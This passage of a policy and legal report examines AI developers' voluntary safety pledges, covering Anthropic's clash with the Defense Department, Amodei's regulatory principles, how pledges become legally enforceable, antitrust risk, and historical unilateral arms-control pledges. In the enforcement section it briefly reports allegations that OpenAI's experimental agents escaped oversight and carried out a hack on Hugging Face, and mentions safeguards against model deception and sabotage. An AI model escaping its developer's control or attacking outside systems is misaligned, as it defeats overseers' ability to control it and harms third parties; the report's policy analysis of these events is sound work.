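The pledges described so far mostly limited what a company would do with its own models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US Defense Department using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans to use Claude in either of the forbidden ways, but argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a product they have bought. Anthropic replied that today's models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what the government could learn by using AI to analyze data it can legally buy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

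After Anthropic refused, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms connected with foreign adversaries. Because of the label, Anthropic could lose business with defence contractors as well as with the department itself.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. It said the contract reflected the same two concerns, but it accepted all lawful uses and relied on existing law, technical safeguards and its own staff to prevent abuse. Within days, after criticism, it added more explicit language on domestic surveillance. OpenAI therefore took on the work Anthropic had lost and kept part of Anthropic's position. The two companies differed mainly over who decides in a doubtful case. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden mass surveillance even where it was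 legal.

Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law. Under these preliminary rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was excluded from defence contracts.

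Other developers watching this dispute would learn that a pledge can hurt the company that makes it when it limits a powerful customer. They would learn less about pledges on testing or security, which the same administration welcomed in September, when Amodei was among the signers. The dispute might also lead developers to write down fewer limits on government use. A researcher could check this by comparing the terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI offered the department before and after February 2026.

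### What Amodei asked for

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to make much of what Anthropic does voluntarily compulsory. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He compares AI with aviation and medicine, where safety rules are mandatory. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles:

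- Developers assess a model's risks before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed third parties test and audit models, and officials can block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Officials can stop training or release if a model reaches a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

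Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government stop a model only in much narrower circumstances. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The table compares the draft with what Amodei and Anthropic said publicly.

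| | June 2026 | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power to stop a model** | The government can block models that outside tests show to be unacceptably risky | The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge, and no other agency may act alone | Officials can block training, internal use or release under clear procedures |
| **State laws** | States keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal law is a minimum, and states can go further in many areas |

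SB 53 also uses the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, to define the catastrophic risks that a company's framework must address. In Anthropic's draft, they also limit when the government can intervene. A high threshold does little damage in a disclosure law, because companies can still write about smaller dangers, but in a law about stopping models it prevents officials from acting on those dangers.

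Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House that summer, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. In June, the Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend its models without asking a judge, which the draft would have prevented. Hashim also feared that Congress would pass the weaker bill and then see no need for a stronger one.

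Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, viewed the draft more favourably. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called it "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. He agreed that its emergency powers were weaker, but pointed out that even someone who took safety seriously might limit powers that a president could use against a company he disliked. Anthropic had recently experienced this. A judge would protect the company from arbitrary treatment, but would also slow the government down when the danger was real.

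The timing also raised suspicion. The blogger thezvi accused Anthropic of trying to override important state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and many of them want stricter rules. A company that wanted the strongest possible law would wait for them, but one that thought AI was about to become much more dangerous might accept a weaker law sooner. Amodei had written in June that AI could change completely in the years it takes Congress to act. But a weak law passed in December could make a stronger one harder to pass in the spring.

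Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Amodei's November principles are closer to what the critics wanted. The critics may have changed his mind, or he may have decided to say publicly what he already thought while his lobbyists pursued something easier to pass. The next draft would help settle this, especially its provisions on state law and on who can stop a model.

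### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the companies it is supposed to regulate. Critics also use the term for companies that shape rules to hurt their competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry body to test models before release, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would slow releases and help China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account of his criticism, collects these remarks. Sacks made them before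 Amodei's November essay, so they don't address its details.

Sacks's claim about start-ups is easier to check. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, and the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new company with ten employees wouldn't have to comply with either. Such rules could still discourage a medium-sized company from growing past the limit, but that effect is much smaller than the one Sacks described.

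His complaint about queues is stronger, but it isn't mainly about capture. If testing delayed every new model by three months, Anthropic would have to wait too, and would gain only if the delay hurt its rivals more. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would also be at least four times the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself, which is some evidence against a purely selfish motive.

The October draft is better evidence for Sacks's suspicion than the November essay. In the draft, Anthropic proposed that developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and that federal law replace several state requirements. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that technology groups object to the cost of complying with different state rules. Uniform rules would save Anthropic money whether or not they improved safety. However, the draft also required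 whistleblower protections, public reports on new models and independent evaluations, which a company interested only in lower costs would probably have left out.

Critics on the left share some of Sacks's distrust but want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligent AI, said in response to the November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

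Legislators can judge a proposed rule without knowing why a company supports it. Knowing the motive would still help them when the company asks for an exemption or offers to write the details, because that is when its interests are most likely to differ from the public's.

### What was law in December 2026

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by 2 December 2026. Competing proposals included the FRONTIER Act, Casar and Sanders's ban, and a framework from the White House (2026) that would override many state laws. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

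| Measure | Status on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **Executive order of 2 June 2026** | In force; companies choose whether to take part |
| **White House accord** | Signed; no legal force |
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Passed in 2026 |
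| **EU rules for general-purpose AI models** | In force since August 2025 |

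## Legal analysis: how a voluntary statement can become enforceable

A company may break the law by ignoring a pledge that no statute required it to make. Older laws forbid companies to mislead customers or investors, and some recent ones require AI developers to follow their own published policies. Suppose Arden, the hypothetical developer, puts this sentence on its website in January: "We will not release a model that fails test X." In June its newest model fails the test, and in July Arden releases the model anyway.

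| Legal route | Who can act | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | A customer whose contract contains the promise | Arden broke it and caused a loss | Compensation |
| **FTC Act, Section 5** | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The sentence was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | An order to stop, with fines for disobeying it |
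| **State consumer law** | State attorneys general, and consumers in many states | Usually, that the sentence was likely to deceive the public | Fines, court orders, repayment |
| **Securities law** | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The sentence was misleading and important to investors; in some cases, also intent | Compensation, fines |
| **California's SB 53** | The state attorney general | Arden didn't follow its published framework, or made misleading statements about its risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
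| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | Arden failed in its duties under the Act | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if higher), or withdrawal of the model |

Contract law helps the public least. A promise normally becomes a contract only when someone gives something in return, and most people who read a company's website give nothing. In 2004 a federal court in North Dakota dismissed a contract claim by passengers whose data Northwest Airlines had shared with NASA despite its privacy policy. The court held that broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts. Arden would have a weaker defense if it had put its sentence in a sales contract with a hospital, or in the kind of binding agreement between developers that Alaga and Schuett discuss.

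### Consumer protection

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that the sentence was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that Arden meant to deceive anyone. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim about a product is material, but Arden could reply that its customers chose its model for price and quality and had never heard of test X.

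The FTC has used this law against companies that broke their privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information but then rented it out. It later rewrote the policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC charged that the original promise was false and that the retroactive change was unfair. Gateway settled, agreed not to repeat either practice and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

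Arden might therefore not escape liability by deleting its sentence in June. But the comparison is imperfect, because Gateway's customers couldn't take their information back, while most of Arden's customers can stop using the model. It works better for a business that signed up for a year because of the pledge.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. Arden might pay little for first breaking its pledge, but an order would make the pledge a legal duty.

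#### The 2026 inquiry and the state lawsuits

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026) noted the next day, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In October the FTC subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing documents suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told the public with what they did, though it doesn't show that voluntary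 safety pledges are the target.

State attorneys general have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive practices law, among others, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's suit of 16 November is closer to Arden's case because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

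The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept strict control over its experimental tests and watched them constantly. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

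The alleged assurance describes OpenAI's practice at the time. This makes it easier to challenge in court than a promise, because the state only has to show that it was untrue when OpenAI made it. If Arden had written "every model we have released has passed test X", the July release would have made that statement false. Because Arden instead wrote about what it would do, it can say that it meant to keep its promise and later changed its mind.

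California wants the court to order monitoring and secure testing and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. If 200,000 customers saw one misleading statement, the court could count it as one violation, for $2,500, or as 200,000, for $500 million. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. It could win that claim even if OpenAI had never promised anything, so a victory for California wouldn't necessarily show that safety promises are enforceable.

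### Securities law

Investors can sue over misleading statements of fact, but not over vague optimism, which American courts call puffery. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive violated the company's ethics code. The court held that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. Courts would treat "We care deeply about safety" the same way. Arden's sentence is more specific, but investors would still need evidence that it was misleading when Arden made it, such as a December email ordering staff to release the model regardless of the test results.

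Anthropic stated as fact in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a prospectus can sue the company if the prospectus contains a false or misleading statement of an important fact, without having to prove that the company intended to mislead them. Federal law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

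If the run had started late because Anthropic was waiting for chips, the company's explanation would have been misleading even though the delay was real. The delay was probably important enough to investors to be legally material. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic had told investors in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

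Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to disclose the delay. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In 2021 an appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing security failures as a possibility when it already knew of one. Anthropic would have risked a similar suit if it had warned that safety work might slow it down without mentioning that this had just happened. Rivals therefore learned of the delay from the prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay.

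This law protects investors' money, though, and not the public's safety. Suppose an investor buys Arden's shares at $100 and the price falls to $85 when the truth about a delay comes out. If $10 of the fall came from a general drop in the market, the investor can recover about $5:

*100 − 85 − 10 = 5*

But suppose investors learn that Arden never delayed its model. They may be pleased that the model will arrive sooner, and the share price may rise. In that case they would have no loss to recover, even though the public did not get the safety measure it was told about.

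The risk of a lawsuit may also encourage a company to promise investors less than it promises everyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down in other ways only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the 14-day wait, which doesn't depend on rivals. The announcement doesn't make the prospectus misleading if the prospectus honestly described Anthropic's plans in October.

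Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Amodei's essays carry legal risk too. Investors who rely on a misleading essay would normally sue under Rule 10b-5, which is much harder than suing over the prospectus because they must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

### Laws that make companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53 removes most of these difficulties because it requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Arden put the sentence in its published framework, it would break the law by releasing the model, even if no customer or investor had read the sentence.

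Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much roughly every eight minutes, based on revenue of about $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Such a penalty would rarely exceed what a company gained by breaking its promise. Arden might lose more from a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules than from the penalty, because customers and staff could leave.

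A developer can also change its framework. It must explain a significant change within 30 days, but the law doesn't require it to wait before acting on the change. Arden could apparently delete its sentence on 1 July, release the model on 2 July and publish its explanation at the end of the month.

About six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first well-known allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and its framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The accusation is not a legal finding, but it shows why an exact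 test like Arden's is easier to enforce, because Arden would have to explain a failed test rather than dispute what its commitment meant.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the Hugging Face attack fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. This may help explain why the caption of the November suit cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

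#### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice as a way to meet that legal duty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

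If Arden had signed the code, the European Commission would judge it largely by whether it had followed the code, which requires companies to have a framework and tells them to keep to it. Breaking the framework would be strong evidence that Arden hadn't controlled its risks. If Arden had not signed, it would still have to obey the Act, but it would need to show its compliance another way and could expect more questions.

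Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches of these duties. A company with $60 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $1.8 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which none of the American routes in the table clearly allows.

### The incentive to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Arden could replace its sentence with "we will consider the results of test X before release", which it could satisfy by briefly discussing a failed test. It could also keep the strict sentence in a voluntary policy and put the weaker one in the document the law requires.

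Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework as proof that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. A more generous explanation is that a company can try a new rule, such as the 14-day wait, in a voluntary policy without risking a penalty if the rule proves unworkable. Both explanations can be true, and in either case the attorney general has less power over the promises that matter most.

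Disclosure duties limit how much a company can leave out. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, so Arden would have to mention its thresholds. It would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Journalists could compare the two policies and ask why Arden had left test X out of one.

SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements, in any setting, about catastrophic risks and how it manages them. Arden would therefore take a legal risk if it kept the strict sentence in its voluntary policy while secretly planning to ignore it. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so Arden might avoid liability by showing that it changed its mind only after making the statement.

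These duties make it riskier for a company to stay silent or lie, but they do little to discourage vague promises. Researchers could repeat Stelling and colleagues' scoring of the frameworks to see whether the promises have become weaker since they gained legal force. They would also need to score the voluntary policies, since a company may have moved its stricter promises there.

### Competition law

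If Arden made its promise jointly with a rival, keeping it could violate competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Neither applies to a decision Arden makes alone, so Arden can delay a model for six weeks and announce the delay publicly. But if Arden and Brook agree that neither will release a model before March, they have limited what customers can buy.

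Authorities have previously acted against companies that agreed to hold back technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled charges that they had conspired to delay equipment for controlling pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Those agreements made products dirtier, while a pause in AI development would aim to make them safer, but that difference might not help developers in an American court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety.

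An agreement doesn't have to be written, and public statements can be evidence of one. A public statement can also be illegal even if no agreement exists. In 2004 Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, used a call with investors to suggest that it would end a price war if its only rival did too. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and obtained a settlement in 2006, without alleging that the rival had accepted.

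Compare two announcements Arden might make:

- "We will delay our next model by six weeks to improve its security."
- "We will delay our next model by six weeks if Brook delays its own."

Only the second statement offers a rival a deal. It would look worse if it gave details useful to Brook but not to customers, if the two companies had talked privately beforehand, or if Brook announced the same delay a few days later. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators carries less risk, because outside scrutiny doesn't directly limit what either company sells.

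A conditional voluntary pledge protects a cautious company better than an unconditional one but is harder to defend in court. The shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett propose could notify developers under a clause in its contract with each of them, which is safer than having one company email its competitors. Courts can still find that companies reached an agreement through a go-between. Arden could instead tie its promise to something other than a rival's conduct, such as a new law or the result of test X.

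In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield found tensions between EU competition law and cooperation on AI safety, and suggested ways to reduce them. Regulators have so far looked more at who controls the industry than at such cooperation. As Keith notes, the FTC's 2024 inquiry concerned the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

A president's approval doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had argued that government officials knew about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The companies that signed the White House accord can probably meet to write testing standards, but using those meetings to agree on release dates would be much riskier. Before doing so, they could ask the Justice Department whether it would object. Even if the department said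 it didn't intend to object, a state or a customer could still sue.

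## Comparison with unilateral policy statements by states

Governments can negotiate limits with a rival without worrying about competition law, but they sometimes announce a limit unilaterally. Comparing these statements with companies' pledges is useful because many of the governments' internal records are now public. Historians can read what President Reagan's advisers told him about a Soviet pledge, whereas outsiders rarely know why OpenAI or Google followed or ignored a competitor's pledge.

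| Statement | What it cost | How others responded | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear withdrawals, 1991** | Thousands of short-range weapons, many of which the armed forces no longer wanted | The Soviet Union announced similar withdrawals eight days later | Bombers leaving alert, but not warheads in storage |
| **Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985–87** | About 19 months without tests | The US kept testing | Almost everything, using seismometers |
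| **US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969** | A working programme of doubtful military value | A treaty in 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | The destruction of American stocks, but not Soviet research |
| **US pledge on anti-satellite missile tests, 2022** | Very little | 37 other countries made the same pledge by January 2025 | Almost everything, by tracking debris |
| **China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, since 1964** | The ability to threaten first use | India made a similar promise; the US and Russia have none today | Only indirect signs |

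### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bidgood and Revill (2026) note in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that he intended to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, though he asked it to take matching steps. On 5 October, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

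Gorbachev's list followed several of Bush's requests closely, including one to keep certain mobile missiles in their bases. This is better evidence that Bush influenced him than the timing alone, because both governments had another reason to act then. Soviet hardliners had tried to seize power in August, and Bush's advisers worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, report that Moscow had the same fear about its weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Gorbachev might have withdrawn some of them without Bush's requests, but probably fewer and later.

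Bush also prepared the announcement carefully. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Some Soviet officials still doubted that the offer was genuine. The Soviet cuts would save about 11 billion roubles by one official's estimate, which may have helped persuade them.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to any inspections. Some steps were easy to see. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how crews at 11 American bases taxied their bombers away from the alert areas the day after the US announcement. Warheads in a bunker are much harder to count, and no treaty has ever limited short-range nuclear weapons. Even so, Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and somewhat expanded Gorbachev's commitments on behalf of the new Russian state, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*.

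According to an account that Bidgood and Revill cite, Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing also prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill for a one-year halt to American tests. Bush signed it in October 1992, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since.

### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985

Gorbachev had tried something similar six years earlier and failed. On 28 July 1985 he wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He announced this publicly the next day and extended the halt several times. In one extension, he promised not to resume testing until the next American test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*.

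The Reagan administration had several reasons for refusing:

- An earlier Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had begun a halt in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later.
- American officials thought the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that it had "finished their tests".
- The United States was developing new nuclear weapons and missile defences, and wanted to test them.
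- Gorbachev had gone public almost at once, which looked to the Americans like propaganda.

The second of these resembles the suspicion that Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models when it announced its delay. A rival can usually find a reason why the timing of a pause suited the side that paused.

Maintaining the moratorium was politically awkward for Gorbachev. In August 1986 an American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts noted that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public (FBIS (1986)). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that in December the Soviet government counted 24 American tests since the halt began and said it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely". Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), all senior Soviet officials, had already proposed privately that testing resume after the first American explosion of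 1987. The Soviet Union resumed testing on those terms in February.

The moratorium may have had a smaller effect. Time reported that in December 1985 Gorbachev suggested he would let American inspectors into the Soviet Union, and Reagan replied that experts from both sides should meet. The two countries held six meetings, measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 and ratified two older testing treaties in 1990. Bidgood and Revill credit the moratorium with helping to revive these discussions. But Reagan had proposed visits to test sites in 1984, before Gorbachev took office, so some of this might have happened without the moratorium.

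A later Russian moratorium was conditional from the start. In 2019 Russia said it would not deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did. It ended the moratorium in August 2025. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's report, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He acknowledges that the lack of deployments may instead have been because Russia couldn't build enough of the missiles. Similarly, when a company promises not to release a model it doesn't have, the lack of a release doesn't show that the promise had an effect.

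### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He added toxins the following February, and the country destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes how Nixon gave up an advanced programme, which included a laboratory in Maryland and an open-air test site. But his science advisers had told him the weapons acted slowly, didn't keep well and were unreliable on the battlefield. He also kept a large nuclear arsenal and a stock of chemical weapons, which his officials considered more useful.

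The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept one on biological weapons alone, and a year later the two governments published identical drafts. Britain had proposed such a treaty before Nixon's announcement, but the announcement probably made agreement easier.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned much of what they knew from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

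The treaty had no inspection system. The United States had publicised the destruction of its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted laboratory, but the Americans learned nothing from this about what Soviet laboratories were doing. These steps may not have convinced the Soviet side either. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview with a senior member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who said the Soviet military wouldn't have believed the Americans whatever they did.

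Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was still reasonable, because the United States lost little by it even though the Soviet Union cheated. A government or company can make a promise without trusting its rivals if it would lose little even when they cheat. It takes a greater risk when it relies on a rival's promise in return.

### The pledge on anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth (Asia Times, *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests*, 2022).

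Canada made the same pledge in May. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). In December the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make the pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions.

The number of countries that joined overstates the pledge's effect, because most of those that followed the United States were promising not to do something they had never done. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, points out that only the United States, Russia, China and India had shown they could destroy a satellite with a direct-ascent missile, and that the other three had not joined. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution and India abstained. Opponents argued, among other things, that the pledge was too narrow and that a binding treaty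 should come first.

The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the country had not said since the Cold War that it planned to field a weapon of this kind, and that it could still test one against an imaginary target. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* adds that the pledge doesn't prevent the United States from developing such missiles or using them in a war. According to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, the United States had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, 14 years before it made the pledge.

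In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary confirmed for the first time that the United States had deployed weapons in orbit (WYSO, *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*, 2026). This didn't break the pledge, which covers only missiles launched from Earth. But Russia had argued that the United States opposed a wider ban because it planned to put weapons in space, and the announcement made that argument more persuasive. The pledge's narrow scope makes compliance easy to check, but other countries can learn little from it about what else the United States is doing in space.

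### China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first

China has said since its first nuclear test in October 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. For most of that time its arsenal was so small that using it first against the United States or the Soviet Union would have been suicidal, so China gave up little by making the promise.

Other governments can't inspect a country's intentions, so they look for indirect signs. For decades, Western analysts believed that China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos and keeps more of its forces ready. A country that wanted only to retaliate might do this too, because missiles that can launch quickly are harder to destroy on the ground. The change makes China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first harder to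 judge, but it doesn't show that China has abandoned it.

The Soviet record gives further reason to doubt such promises. The Soviet Union also promised, in 1982, not to use nuclear weapons first, but East German documents that came to light after the Cold War showed that the Warsaw Pact had planned to use them early in a war. Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

China has kept its no-first-use pledge for more than 60 years, but the real test would be a war that it was losing to another nuclear power. In another contribution to Bidgood and Revill's report, Tong Zhao suggests that other governments stop dismissing the pledge and ask China what it covers. They could ask, for example, whether it forbids China to threaten first use or to set off a weapon as a warning during a crisis. The answers would make a breach easier to recognise, though they wouldn't prove that China was sincere.

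### Osgood's proposal

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for one-sided restraint in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension.
2. Before each step, it says what it will do and when, and invites its rival to respond in some way of the rival's choosing.
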